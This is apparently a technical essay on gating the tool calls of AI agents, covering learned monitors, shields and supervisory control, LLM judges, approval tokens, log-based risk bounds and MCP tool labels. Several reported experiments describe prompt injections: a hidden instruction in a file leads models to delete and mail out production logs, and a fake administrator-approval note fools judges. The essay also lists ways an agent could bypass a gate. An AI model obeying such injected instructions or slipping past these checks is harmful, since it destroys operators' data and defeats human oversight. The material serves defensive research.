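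| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, no special training | 39.5% | 59.4% |

Training on actual outcomes worked much better than training on a language model's judgment of each action. But ReGuard's monitor overestimated its fallback policy's ability to recover. It flagged as unsafe only 56% of the actions from which that policy would fail.

The researchers then used ReGuard to protect other models that were driving. They compared it with a monitor that had learned to predict only whether the next step would cause a crash. That monitor stopped the simulation when it detected danger, which prevented crashes but didn't get more cars to the goal. Adding a fallback policy helped little, because the monitor often detected danger too late for the car to recover.

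In the third setting, ReGuard gave written advice to a simulated driver, played by another language model. ReGuard intervened when it judged the driver's intended action unsafe, which reduced the failure rate from 54.7% to 25.4%. For a driver that listened only to advice that sounded urgent, the rate fell from 67.8% to 57.1%. ReGuard was given the correct steering direction, so this tested how well it could persuade the driver.

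An agent can usually decline to make a trial call, so the fallback policy matters less than it does in a moving car. The monitor could still be valuable. Developers could run many known synchronisation tools on test servers and check the archive after each call. A monitor trained on these outcomes might learn that such calls are riskier when the target contains files missing from the source. It could then flag the call to sync_folders if the agent had already listed both folders. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs simulators with reliable information about outcomes, which many kinds of agent don't have.

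For a new tool, the monitor's verdict would also depend on how it treats uncertainty. Suppose that 95% of the tools in training with similar descriptions copy files and 5% mirror them. Let the margin be 1 if the archive survives and −1 if it doesn't. ReGuard's formula averages over possible outcomes, which gives

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9

This is positive, so the monitor would allow a call with a 5% chance of destroying the archive. To block it, the designers would have to score the loss below −19. The paper also mentions a stricter definition, under which a state is safe only if every world consistent with the agent's information is safe. A monitor using that definition would block sync_folders on both the copying and the mirroring server.

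## What a gate on each call can enforce

A trained monitor can only estimate whether a call is safe. If engineers can list the states that matter and everything that can lead from one to another, a program can compute exactly which calls a gate has to block.

### A safe set made of separate states

The discrete counterpart of a barrier is a finite set of states. From every state in the set, some permitted action keeps the system in the set, whatever happens in the environment. Waiting counts as an action if the system can wait.

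Suppose an agent emails customers through a tool that engineers understand well. The tool puts each message in a queue, and the mail server sends it some minutes later. A customer can withdraw consent at any time, and no message may go out after that. A program finds the safe set by removing states:

| Customer's consent | Message | What can happen without the agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given | None | The customer withdraws consent | Keep |
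| Withdrawn | None | Nothing harmful | Keep |
| Given | In the queue | The server sends it, or the customer withdraws consent | Remove in round 2 |
| Withdrawn | In the queue | The server sends it | Remove in round 1 |
| Withdrawn | Sent after the withdrawal | The harm is done | Remove at the start |

The program first removes the state that breaks the rule. Then, in each round, it removes every state from which an event outside the agent's control can lead to a removed state. Round 1 removes the state in which consent is gone and a message is still queued. The agent could try to delete the message, but the server might send it first. Round 2 removes the state with consent and a queued message, because the customer might withdraw consent before the message goes out. Nothing is left to remove in round 3, so the program stops.

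The gate allows only calls that keep the system in the two remaining states, so it never lets the agent queue a message. A gate that checked only the next state would allow it, since queuing a message with the customer's consent breaks no rule. With the message queued, the system would be in a permitted state but, like the car two feet from the wall, would have no sure way to avoid a violation. If the tool sent messages immediately instead of queuing them, the gate could allow a message whenever the customer consents.

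Some systems can't wait, such as the delivery drone in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024). The drone moves between buildings on a grid, and wind can push it into a neighbouring square. The program removes a square if, whichever direction the drone chooses, the wind could carry it into a square the program has already removed. The running time grows only in proportion to the size of the description, and designers can leave out features that don't affect safety, such as the temperature. The best current methods handle billions of states.

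This kind of calculation goes back to supervisory control, a theory that Ramadge and Wonham published in 1987. The theory divides events into those a supervisor can prevent and those it has to accept, and aims for a supervisor that is safe and otherwise as permissive as possible. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought a similar calculation to machine learning. Before training starts, a program computes a shield from a safety rule and a rough description of the environment. The description can have far fewer states than the real environment, but it must allow for everything the environment might do.

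### Which rules a gate can enforce

Many useful rules concern the number and order of calls. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out which rules a gate can enforce if it has a record of the calls that have run and must decide on each new one before it runs. The gate must never let a violation through, and it must not disturb an agent that follows the rule. Ray proves that such a gate exists exactly when the rule meets two conditions:

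- Every violation happens at a definite call, after which nothing can put it right. Logicians call a rule of this kind a safety property.
- The gate can recognise that call before it runs, using its record and any facts that it receives from outside.

The gate then blocks exactly the calls that would complete a violation. Ray's example is an assistant that sends email and transfers money. To enforce a daily limit for each recipient, the gate keeps a running total of each recipient's transfers for the day and blocks any transfer that would take that total over the limit. It needs a trusted clock, because otherwise the agent could supply a false date. To enforce "send nothing after the user revokes access", the gate only has to record whether the user has revoked access.

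Suppose the rule is that the agent must confirm every payment later. An agent that pays and then confirms is following the rule, so the gate has to let the payment through. If the agent never confirms, the money has already gone. At no point has the agent definitely broken the rule, because it could still confirm. Letting the gate replace calls as well as block them doesn't help.

An edit automaton, an older kind of monitor, can enforce this rule by holding the payment back until the confirmation arrives and then releasing both. This fails if the payment has to go out first, for example because the agent needs the receipt number to confirm it. A stricter rule may be good enough. A gate can enforce "no payment until the user has approved the amount", and it can also enforce "no second payment while the first is unconfirmed", which limits the damage to one payment.

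*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules on the order of calls and on where data may flow. One rule requires a calendar agent to email every attendee immediately after it changes a meeting. A gate can refuse all other calls until the emails have gone out, but it can't make the agent send them. If the agent stops after changing the meeting, the attendees won't have been told about the change, even though no forbidden call has run.

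Someone who writes many rules may also want to check whether each one can ever block a call. Ray shows that no program can check this for every rule if rules may use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero. A program can check it if the counters only go up and are compared with fixed limits, which is enough for spending caps and limits on the number of trial calls.

### When the facts come from a judge

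Software can look up a running total or a revoked permission, but some rules require judgement. For example, Ray's assistant must never email personal data to anyone outside an approved list. Software can easily check the list, but only a fallible judge, usually a language model, can decide whether a text contains personal data.

A gate that relies on a judge will miss some violations and block some harmless calls. The information available about a call limits how low the rate of false blocks can be at a given miss rate, and combining several judges that use the same information can't overcome that limit. Misses also accumulate over a run, as a robot's small risks at each step do.

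Ray had 23 judges rate 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents. Of these, 97 were ordinary user tasks and 35 were attackers' goals. With a threshold chosen from data to keep misses below 10%, one of the better judges, Gemma-2-9B, missed 1% of the attackers' goals but blocked 78% of the ordinary tasks. At a fixed threshold, adding a short note claiming that an administrator had already approved the action raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the eleven judges tested.

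The judges in that test had no context, which can matter a lot. In another test, Ray gave each of 123 tool calls two histories that differed only in whether the user or a tool's output had asked for the call. A 7-billion-parameter model rated the unauthorized version as riskier in 116 pairs, while a 3-billion-parameter model did so in only 15.

A block can also change what the agent does next. Ray describes two agents that behave identically without a gate. After a block, one stops and the other may try a new violation, so the other needs further checks. Logs from runs without a gate can't show which kind of agent it is. Ray therefore ran an agent on 949 tasks under each of three conditions:

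| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.7% | 25.4% |
| Judge with 3 billion parameters | 78% | 0.4% | 18.0% |
| Judge with 7 billion parameters | 12% | 3.2% | 24.3% |

The smaller judge stopped most attacks, but mainly by blocking most calls. In a separate comparison on 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without this judge and five succeeded only with it. For the larger judge, the numbers were 29 and 22, a difference that could be due to chance.

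A gate can wrongly block fewer proposals at the same level of risk if it records what it has blocked. In a simple model by Ray, the agent gets a second attempt after a block. That attempt is a violation 60% of the time if the blocked proposal looked suspicious and 2% of the time if it looked innocuous, although the judge gives it the same score in both cases. With the overall risk held to 5%, a gate with a memory wrongly blocks an average of 0.55 proposals per run, compared with 0.86 for a gate that uses only the current score and the step.

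### Approvals that a call uses up

*Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026) combines rules about calls with the removal of bad states. It describes the system as a Petri net, a diagram in which places hold marks. Each action takes marks from some places and adds marks to others, and can happen only if the marks it needs are there.

An approval is one such mark. When a person approves a software release, the net gains a mark, and deploying the release spends it. If there were no approvals at the start, then

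unspent approvals = approvals given − deployments

The number of marks can't fall below zero, so deployments can never outnumber approvals. An ordinary "approved" flag is weaker, because the agent could use it again for a second deployment. A mark can also carry a fingerprint of the approved software, so the agent can't use it to deploy a different version. Budgets work the same way. An agent allowed 50 calls starts with 50 marks and uses up one with each call.

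A call can run only if software recognises which action it stands for, a validator accepts its arguments, the necessary marks are present, and a supervisor permits the action. An injected instruction can't create a missing mark, however persuasive it is.

The supervisor can refuse the agent's calls, but it can't block tool results, human decisions or outside incidents. A program computes the supervisor by removing bad states, as in the email example. It also removes states from which the run can no longer finish, because a supervisor that refuses every call is safe but useless. A run can finish with the task done, a decision not to act, or a handover to a person. Each kind of removal can create more states for the other to remove, so the program alternates between them until nothing changes.

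Gu and Zhu apply this to an agent that releases software. The agent writes a patch, runs tests and a security scan, gets a person's approval and starts a rollout, which the deployment system finishes on its own. An incident can freeze releases at any time, and nothing may go live during a freeze.

The program removes the state where a rollout is under way during a freeze, because the deployment system may complete the rollout. It then removes the state where a rollout is under way without a freeze, because an incident may occur before the rollout finishes. The supervisor must therefore refuse to start any rollout, so the agent can never release anything. An abort command doesn't solve the problem, because the rollout may go live before the agent aborts it.

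The solution is to split the rollout into two calls, so that the deployment system first prepares the new version without making it public and then publishes it in a separate call. The supervisor can safely allow the rollout to start because it can refuse the publishing call during a freeze. With this split, the system has 32 states, and the supervisor permits all 30 that don't break the rule. Similarly, if the email agent's tool saved a draft and a separate call sent it immediately, the gate could check the customer's consent just before sending.

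The proof concerns the net, and it carries over to the real system under four assumptions. Gu and Zhu describe how each can fail:

| Assumption | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| The net starts with the right marks | It starts with an approval that nobody gave |
| Each step in the net matches what really happens | The software mistakes a call that deletes the production database for one that deletes the test database |
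| The forbidden states cover every relevant harm | The designers forgot to include leaked credentials |
| No action or event bypasses the net | The agent deploys from a command line, or nobody reports an incident |

Engineers can isolate the agent and withhold the necessary credentials so that it can't bypass the net, but these measures don't ensure that someone reports an incident in time.

Gu and Zhu tested the design with a script in place of a language model. The script usually proposed the correct next step, but sometimes it jumped ahead or followed an injected instruction to deploy immediately. In 10,000 runs at each setting, the net blocked every unapproved deployment. With a classifier that looked only for injected instructions, about 15% of runs ended in an unapproved deployment even without injections, because the script sometimes deployed too early. The net's perfect result follows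 from its design, since a deployment can't run without an approval. The script also completed every task, but it always moved on after a refusal, whereas a real agent might repeat the call or give up.

The most permissive supervisor can refuse more proposals than a stricter one if the agent keeps proposing forbidden calls. Suppose an agent has an even chance of entering a harmless state in which 99% of its proposals are for a forbidden call. A supervisor that lets it enter will refuse an average of 49.5 proposals per run, while one that keeps it out will refuse an average of one. Both are equally safe, but each refusal requires another call to the language model.

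### Limits on a tool that nobody has seen run

A gate can enforce several limits on trial calls without knowing what the tool does:

| Limit | What the gate needs to know |
|---|---|
| At most five trial calls | How many have run |
| No trial without a new backup | Whether a backup has finished since the last trial |
| At most 100 euros for all trials | A cap on each charge from outside the tool, such as a prepaid card |
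| Only scratch folders as arguments | The text of the call and where the scratch folders are |

In a Petri net, the agent would start with five trial marks and no backup marks. Each finished backup would add a backup mark, and each call to sync_folders would remove one mark of each kind. The gate would block any trial before the first backup, allow one after it, and block the next until another backup finished. If a trial only checked for a backup mark without removing it, one backup would allow all five trials, even if colleagues had added files between them.

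These limits apply to calls, but a call may have effects they don't cover. The net can guarantee that a backup precedes each trial, but not that the tool leaves the backup intact. One permitted call could schedule a job that runs every night, so a limit of five calls doesn't limit the tool to five changes. The gate can require both folders named in a call to sync_folders to be scratch folders, but it can't prevent the tool from also emptying a shared recycle bin that the tool's documentation doesn't mention.

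The rule "no call may delete the only copy of a file" is a safety property, because the loss happens at a specific call. The gate still can't enforce it for an unfamiliar tool without also blocking harmless calls, because neither the gate nor a judge with the same information can always tell a copying tool from a mirroring tool before the first call.

Alglave and Cousot (2026), in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, prove that the most permissive safe gate allows a call only if the call is acceptable in every situation that fits the gate's observations. In their example, an app checks a passport application, and the applicant then edits the form without the app recording it. More analysis of the old record can't reveal the edit. If a service reports edits, the gate can distinguish the unchanged form from the changed one.

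The guarantee also depends on the designers' list of possible situations. Adding situations can only make the gate stricter, but leaving one out can break the assumption that each step in the net matches what really happens. For example, if the designers assume that sync_folders only copies files, the net will record a copy even when the server deletes part of the archive.

A reliable statement of what the tool deletes would give the gate the missing information. Doshi and colleagues point out that MCP's tool labels are optional and that its guidance is to treat tools as untrusted. Without such a statement, the gate can enforce a stricter rule, such as refusing any call to an unfamiliar tool if the call names the archive.

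## Bounding the risk of harm from logged calls

Even familiar tools sometimes go wrong, so a gate that refuses every call that could cause harm may leave an agent with little to do. An operator may prefer to accept a small risk if someone can calculate its size. Most agents log each call and its result, and Baheri and Wei (2026) use such logs to compute an upper limit on the probability that an agent does irreversible harm during a task. Their method comes closer than any other published work to a safe-set guarantee for tool-using agents.

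### Four assumptions

The states are again short lists of yes-or-no facts, and the actions are types of tool call. If the danger of a call depends on an argument, such as a file path, the engineer has to split the call into several types or add a fact that captures the difference. The method then assumes the following:

- The present facts and the chosen call fix the probability of each next state. The rest of the transcript makes no difference, and the probabilities don't change over time.
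- Harm is permanent. Once the system enters a harmful state it stays there, whatever the agent does next.
- In every harmless state the agent can call HALT, which ends the task safely.
- The probabilities do not depend on which language model makes the call.

Because a harmful state is permanent (absorbing), harm occurred during the task if and only if the system is in a harmful state at the end. Under the last assumption, an operator can replace the language model without repeating the calculation. The assumption is reasonable for a file system, which deletes a file the same way whoever requests it.

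### From logs to a worst case

If the probabilities were known, a program could compute the risk by working backwards from the end of the task. With no calls left, the risk is 1 in a harmful state and 0 in any other. With k calls left, the risk in a harmless state s is

V_k(s) = max over permitted calls a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_{k−1}(s′)

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that call a leads from s to s′. The sum is the average risk after the call, and the maximum assumes that the agent always picks the most dangerous call it is allowed to make. The result therefore holds for any agent that makes only permitted calls, including one following an attacker's instructions.

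In practice the probabilities have to come from the logs. For each combination of state and call, the program counts how often each next state followed. It then considers every set of probabilities whose total difference from the observed frequencies is at most a radius β:

β = √( (2/n) × ln( (2^m − 2) × R / δ ) )

In this formula, n is the number of logged visits to the combination, m is the number of possible next states from it, and R is the number of combinations. The engineer chooses δ, the accepted probability that unrepresentative logs leave the true probabilities outside the radius for at least one combination.

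For example, with three possible outcomes, 100 combinations and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is ln(6 × 100 / 0.05) = ln(12,000), or about 9.39. With 1,000 visits, β = √(18.79 / 1,000), or about 0.137. The total difference counts each shift in probability twice, once for the outcome that loses it and once for the outcome that gains it, so at most half of β can move from harmless outcomes to a harmful one. The last column below gives the highest risk from a single call if harm is possible but never occurred in the logs.

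| Logged visits | Radius β | Highest risk from one call |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | above 2 | 100% |
| 5 | 1.94 | 97% |
| 100 | 0.433 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 0.137 | 6.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.043 | 2.2% |
| 47,000 | 0.020 | 1.0% |

Two sets of probabilities can differ by at most 2 in total, so fewer than five visits say nothing at all.

The program now repeats the backward calculation with the worst probabilities within the radius, which it finds at every step by moving as much probability as the radius allows from the safest next states to the most dangerous ones. If an agent can make ten calls, each with 1,000 harmless visits in the logs and harm on its list of possible outcomes, the limit on the risk of harm for the whole task reaches 51%. With 47,000 visits for each call, it is 9.6%. A call adds nothing to this limit if its list includes neither harm nor any state that could lead to harm.

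These numbers are high partly because the formula is crude for rare outcomes. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar shield but gives each outcome its own interval, using the standard Clopper-Pearson method. With the same 100 combinations and three outcomes, 1,000 visits without harm would bound the risk from one call at 0.93% instead of 6.9%.

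Their data came from a simulator, which can supply a fixed number of samples for each combination. In an agent's logs, the number of visits depends on what happened earlier, since an agent may abandon a tool after its first error. Baheri and Wei therefore fix n for each combination before anyone looks at the logs. The program uses the first n visits and discards the rest. If there are fewer than n, it assumes any outcome on the list could have any probability.

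This precaution prevents a common mistake, which is to recompute the limit every night and stop as soon as it looks low enough. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, show that someone who keeps collecting data this way can be certain of eventually reaching a point where the interval excludes the true value. They found the error in most earlier work on this kind of estimate. Their remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that hold for all sample sizes at once. Their implementation needed, on average, a fiftieth of the samples required by the previous best method. Baheri and Wei recommend such a sequence for existing logs.

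### Choosing which calls to forbid

The limit on risk depends on which calls the agent may make. To build the list of permitted calls, called the shield, the program starts by permitting every call. It then forbids one call in one state at a time until the limit at the start of the task is no higher than a chosen risk ε. It gives priority to forbidding calls that add a lot of risk and that a competent agent rarely needs, and it tries to keep the goal reachable.

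This procedure always ends, because an agent that can only call HALT causes no harm. It may forbid more than necessary, since it considers one removal at a time. The same logs can serve both to choose the shield and to certify it. If the true probabilities lie within the radius everywhere, the limit is valid for every possible shield, including one chosen after seeing the data.

### How the computed risk resembles h

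The unused part of the accepted risk can serve as a safety margin:

h = ε − V_k(s)

where V_k(s) is now the worst-case value from the logs. The calculation sets the risk in each state at least as high as the average risk after any permitted call, so

average of h after the call ≥ h before the call

This is a barrier condition in which the margin may not shrink at all, but it applies only to the average margin. Suppose the accepted risk is 5% and the present risk is 4%, so h is 0.01. A call has a one in ten chance of leading to a state with a 40% risk, and otherwise leads to a state with no risk. The average risk after the call is still 4%, so the shield can permit it. But in one run out of ten h drops to −0.35, and the guarantee doesn't then require h to rise again, although the agent could still call HALT.

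*A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2023) shows that barrier functions and calculations over a finite list of states approximate the same backward recursion. A barrier function for a random system gives a quick limit on the probability of leaving the safe set, based on how much the function can rise on average in one step. The finite calculation can come as close to the true probability as one likes, but greater accuracy takes more computing.

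Their example also shows why a barrier with only two values is so weak. A point starts within 0.25 of zero, drifts at random for ten steps, and must stay between −1 and 1. A smooth barrier function proves that it does so with probability at least 82.75%. A function that is 0 inside the safe set and 1 outside proves nothing, because it gives a point in the middle the same value as a point at the edge, which is more likely to leave. For an archive that is either intact or lost, the computed risk of loss provides the values in between, if the probabilities are available.

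Control engineers have also applied the barrier condition directly to the probability of staying safe. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2021) do this in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificate for Long-term Safety* because a controller that keeps the risk small at each instant can still let it add up over time. *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* (2024) keeps the condition linear in the action, so a quadratic program can enforce it, as in the original method.

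A true barrier keeps the system in the safe set on every path for as long as it runs. The limit from the logs covers only one task with a fixed number of calls, and it permits harm on some paths. At an accepted risk of 5% per task, the chance of harm somewhere in 20 tasks can reach 64%. The separate 5% chance that the logs were misleading doesn't average out over many tasks, because every task relies on the same logs.

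### What the experiments found

Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a 7-by-7 grid where they knew the true probabilities. An agent had to get from one corner to the opposite one in at most 16 moves without entering the nine cells in the middle, and each move had a 16% chance of slipping. Without a shield, the worst possible agent almost always entered those cells.

With logs from 12,000 episodes and an accepted risk of 10%, the program built a shield and certified a risk of at most 7.2%, while the exact worst case was 0.9%. An adversary that always chose the most dangerous permitted move entered the block in 1.0% of 40,000 episodes, and a competent agent and a random one each did so in 0.0%. More logs brought the certified figure for the same shield closer to the exact one, from 18.9% with 3,000 episodes to 2.3% with 120,000. Because the program discarded surplus visits, the shield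 forbade 50.5% of the available state-action pairs, compared with 25.5% if it could have used all the data.

The second experiment tested whether the guarantee holds across different logs. The researchers drew 100 datasets of 2,500 episodes and another 100 of 12,000, and built a new shield from each. The true risk stayed below both the certified limit and the accepted 10% every time. It averaged 0.2% for the smaller datasets and 0.8% for the larger ones, because with more data the program could forbid less.

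The remaining tests used the simulated file system. The agent had to read files until it obtained confirmation, then make an authorized change in a production directory. It could also change permissions, write, delete, send messages or halt. Each call had a 12% chance of misfiring. The agent could do harm either by giving itself access to production before confirmation and then writing or deleting there, or by deleting something elsewhere and then sending a message.

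The logs contained 4,000 episodes from a competent agent that never did either. This makes the test relevant to trial calls, because the shield had to deal with dangers that no log recorded. The researchers compared five shields built from these logs, averaging over 200 repetitions:

| Shield | Certified risk | Risk with an adversary | State-action pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baheri and Wei's | 0% | 0% | 4.2% |
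| Observed frequencies taken as exact | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Certificate for the logging agent only | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Bayesian estimate | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Forbid any pair seen fewer than ten times | None | 0% | 80.2% |

A competent agent succeeded in 99% of episodes behind each shield. The second shield failed because it assigned zero probability to outcomes that had never been observed. It therefore certified zero risk, blocked nothing, and let the adversary cause harm every time. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues saw a milder version of this failure in three simulated environments, where shields that treated observed frequencies as exact often missed their safety target when samples were limited. Shields that allowed for uncertainty met the target, but in one environment the smallest samples were too small to build such a shield.

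The certified risk of zero in the first row must come from the lists of outcomes, which show that the permitted calls have no route to harm. It can't come from the counts, because with 4,000 visits per combination, the radius formula leaves a risk of around 3% for any permitted call that has harm on its list. The method closed both routes to harm by forbidding about four of the 96 combinations.

The third shield, which covered only the agent that produced the logs, failed as soon as another agent took over. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that also depends on the agent. It learns the agent's typical behaviour and intervenes when the predicted chance of staying safe falls too low. In simulated household tasks, the strictest setting cut unsafe outcomes from 40.6% to 2.6%, but it also cut completed tasks from 59.4% to 10.4%. When the monitor warned the agent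 instead of stopping it, 14.1% of outcomes were unsafe and 47.7% of tasks were completed. The monitor learned from 30 runs per task, whereas the formal guarantee would have required between 530 and 100,000 in these tasks. Thirty ordinary runs may be enough for a useful warning, but they are weak evidence of what an agent will do when it starts experimenting with a new tool.

In the third experiment, seven controllers used the file system behind the shield built from the scripted agent's logs. They were the scripted agent and three Qwen2.5 language models, each model at two settings of randomness. Each controller ran 150 episodes, and in 39 of these the first file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. The table shows results for the scripted agent and for the models with randomness turned off.

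| Controller | Unsafe without shield | Unsafe with shield | Success without shield | Success with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 billion parameters | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

None of the 1,050 shielded episodes ended in harm, which puts the average rate of harm below 0.29% with 95% confidence. Without the shield, the largest model followed the hidden instruction in 31 of the 39 attacked episodes. The shield blocked only the 39 injected deletions among that model's calls. The smallest model always began by trying to change permissions and never completed the task.

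These models are small and far weaker than the agents companies now use, and the researchers chose the environment's six kinds of call and four facts. A stronger model could not do more harm through the permitted calls, because the limit already covers the worst agent. But it might be better at finding an effect that the four facts leave out, and a test in an environment built from those facts can't detect that.

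The fourth experiment was the statistical test for missing facts, which checks for signs that the previous state still affects what happens next. It found no such signs in the combinations with enough data, 160 on the grid and 15 in the file system.

If hidden history can change the probabilities by a total of η, the limit on risk rises by up to η/2 for each call. In the file system, the largest difference the test measured was 0.08, well within what chance would produce. But a real difference of that size would raise the limit by up to 40 percentage points over ten calls. Keeping the increase to one point over those calls would require η to be at most 0.002, and the test is much too coarse to establish that.

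### What the method can say about an unfamiliar tool

The logs contain no calls to sync_folders, so whether its first call on the archive is judged safe depends entirely on the engineer's list of possible outcomes, and nobody knows what belongs on that list for an unfamiliar tool. If the list includes losing the only copy of a file, the worst-case risk is 100%, but if it doesn't, the call is counted as adding no risk.

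Related methods need the same information. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) compute a shield from a fixed dataset and assume they know which transitions are possible. Kueffner and colleagues explain that no finite number of samples can rule out an outcome of arbitrarily small probability.

The usual workaround is to assume a minimum probability for every possible outcome, as in the tightrope example. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues do this in some of their experiments. If that minimum were 1%, about 370 trials with the same result would rule out any other result at 95% confidence. The assumption is an odd fit for software, where the uncertainty is mostly about conditions that nobody has tried, and repeating the same trial doesn't reduce it. A mirroring tool deletes extra files every time, so one test with an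 extra dummy file reveals the deletion, but a tool that mirrors only when a certain server setting is on would pass thousands of tests with the setting off.

Trials on scratch folders also don't automatically count towards the archive. Safety depends on which folder the call names, so calls on the two folders belong to different combinations, and even ten thousand harmless calls on scratch folders leave the archive's count at zero. An engineer could merge them into a single type of call, described by a fact such as "the target contains files missing from the source". The trials would then count, but only if we assume that the tool treats both folders alike. Safe exploration requires the same kind of analogy, and the logs can't confirm this assumption before the first call on the archive.

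The method is more useful for the rest of the trial phase. To test sync_folders, an agent has to list both folders, back up the archive, create scratch folders and compare their contents afterwards. It may have thousands of logged calls to the tools for these steps, but it could still easily do damage with them, for instance by copying in the wrong direction and overwriting the archive with an old backup. A shield can limit that risk and also forbid any call to sync_folders that names the archive. If the certified risk from the familiar calls is 2%, and the operator separately accepts a 1% risk from the trial itself, the total risk is at most 3%.

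That sum is valid only if the trial leaves the familiar tools working as they did in the logs. If sync_folders changes permissions or fills the disk, a backup command that never failed before may fail. So software should check the facts again after the trial, and the agent should call HALT if they don't match what it expected.

Baheri and Wei suggest that agents in the same environment could pool their logs. A tool that is new to one team may have a long record with another. That record would help if the tool hasn't changed and the logs show what happened to the files as well as the returned text. But someone still needs a good reason to rule out deletion before the shield can allow the first call on the archive.

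## Labels that say whether a call can be undone

The developers of sync_folders know whether it deletes files, and they could use a label to tell the agent. MCP has supported such labels since March 2025, when a revision of the specification introduced annotations, optional properties that a server attaches to a tool.

### MCP's four hints

A blog post about annotations (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes four yes-or-no hints and their default values. The last two columns show how an honest developer might set the hints for sync_folders if both folders are on the team's own server.

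| Hint | Meaning | If missing | Copying tool | Mirroring tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | No | No | No |
| destructiveHint | Its changes can destroy something, not just add to it | Yes | No | Yes |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call is safe | No | Yes | Yes |
| openWorldHint | It deals with outside parties or systems | Yes | No | No |

Only destructiveHint separates the copying tool from the mirroring tool, and only if the copying tool doesn't overwrite older versions of files, since that is destructive too. The idempotent label doesn't show that a call is safe, because a mirroring tool does all its damage on the first call.

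By default, a tool without labels is treated as one that may destroy things and reach outside systems, so the unlabeled sync_folders is handled like a tool that its developer has marked as destructive. If the application acts on these defaults, it protects the archive but also delays every harmless tool whose developer never filled in the labels.

A server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files. Model Context Protocol's July 2026 specification therefore requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The protocol's developer reference page, *Class ToolAnnotations*, adds that clients should never base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers. Labels from these servers have almost no use, because clients should disregard reassurances and, under the defaults, should already assume what a warning would tell them.

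Before the maintainers adopted the hints, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag that it can't trust, and Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers. The maintainers compromised by calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it.

A company that runs its own servers has good reason to trust their labels. But according to Model Context Protocol, most clients treat a server as trusted once it is installed. A user who installs a server from a marketplace usually hasn't checked whether its developer understood destructiveHint, and even an honest developer can mislabel a tool.

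The hints also describe a whole tool, not a particular call. Suppose sync_folders had a third argument, delete_extra. The developer would have to mark the tool destructive because some calls delete files, even though a call with delete_extra set to false might be harmless. A group of companies that build MCP software is considering whether servers should work out some annotations when a tool is called. MCPProxy's *Deep Dive* (2026), from a maker of software that routes MCP calls, mentions a separate proposal for a "reversibleHint", which would mark tools whose effects someone can undo.

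### How many tools have a useful label

In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) counted the labels on remote servers in the official MCP registry. In July 2026 they asked 9,234 servers for their tool lists, without calling any tool. Of these, 4,838 listed at least one tool, for a total of 98,291 tools.

Of all the tools, 74% had at least one hint, but only 12.9% had a meaningful destructiveHint. This hint only means something for a tool that can change things, and most of the tools that had it were marked read-only. The 12.9% includes 3.1% labelled as destructive and 9.8% labelled as making only non-destructive changes. A single publisher raised the 74% figure by supplying 45% of all the tools and setting all four hints on every one, but leaving it out barely changes the destructiveHint shares.

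The 3.1% doesn't measure how common destructive tools are. Many tools only read data, and the census recorded servers' declarations rather than their tools' actual behavior.

*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) took a random sample of 400 servers that run on the user's own computer and tried to start each one once. Only 195 worked, and 58.8% of their 2,766 tools had no annotations. Developers seem to decide whether to annotate a whole server at once, since 72 servers had annotations on every tool, 122 had none, and no server had them on only some tools. In a hand-picked set of well-known servers, 41.5% of tools had no annotations, so a study of popular servers overstates coverage.

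Afsar's 58.8% is the share of tools with no label of any kind, so the comparable census figure is the 26.0% of tools that are unlabelled, not the 12.9%. Most of the difference comes from the one large publisher. Without its tools, the census figure rises to 47.2%. The remaining 12 points may reflect a real difference between remote and local servers, and may also be partly chance, because labelling varies by server and a few servers with hundreds of tools can move the total. Either way, an agent has roughly an even chance of finding no label on a tool from outside that publisher's collection.

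Even a complete set of hints leaves out much of what an agent needs to know about recovery. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent with a budget of 1,500 euros that books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel at the same time. It cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. None of the four hints can show that one booking is refundable and the other isn't, which call cancels a booking, or whether a booking went through.

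### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose a more detailed label with five classes:

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside has changed | Act |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore the exact earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
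| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Recovery is impossible | Never act alone |

Sending content to outsiders is classed as R4 even if the sender can delete the stored message. The classes don't cover what happens if a tool malfunctions.

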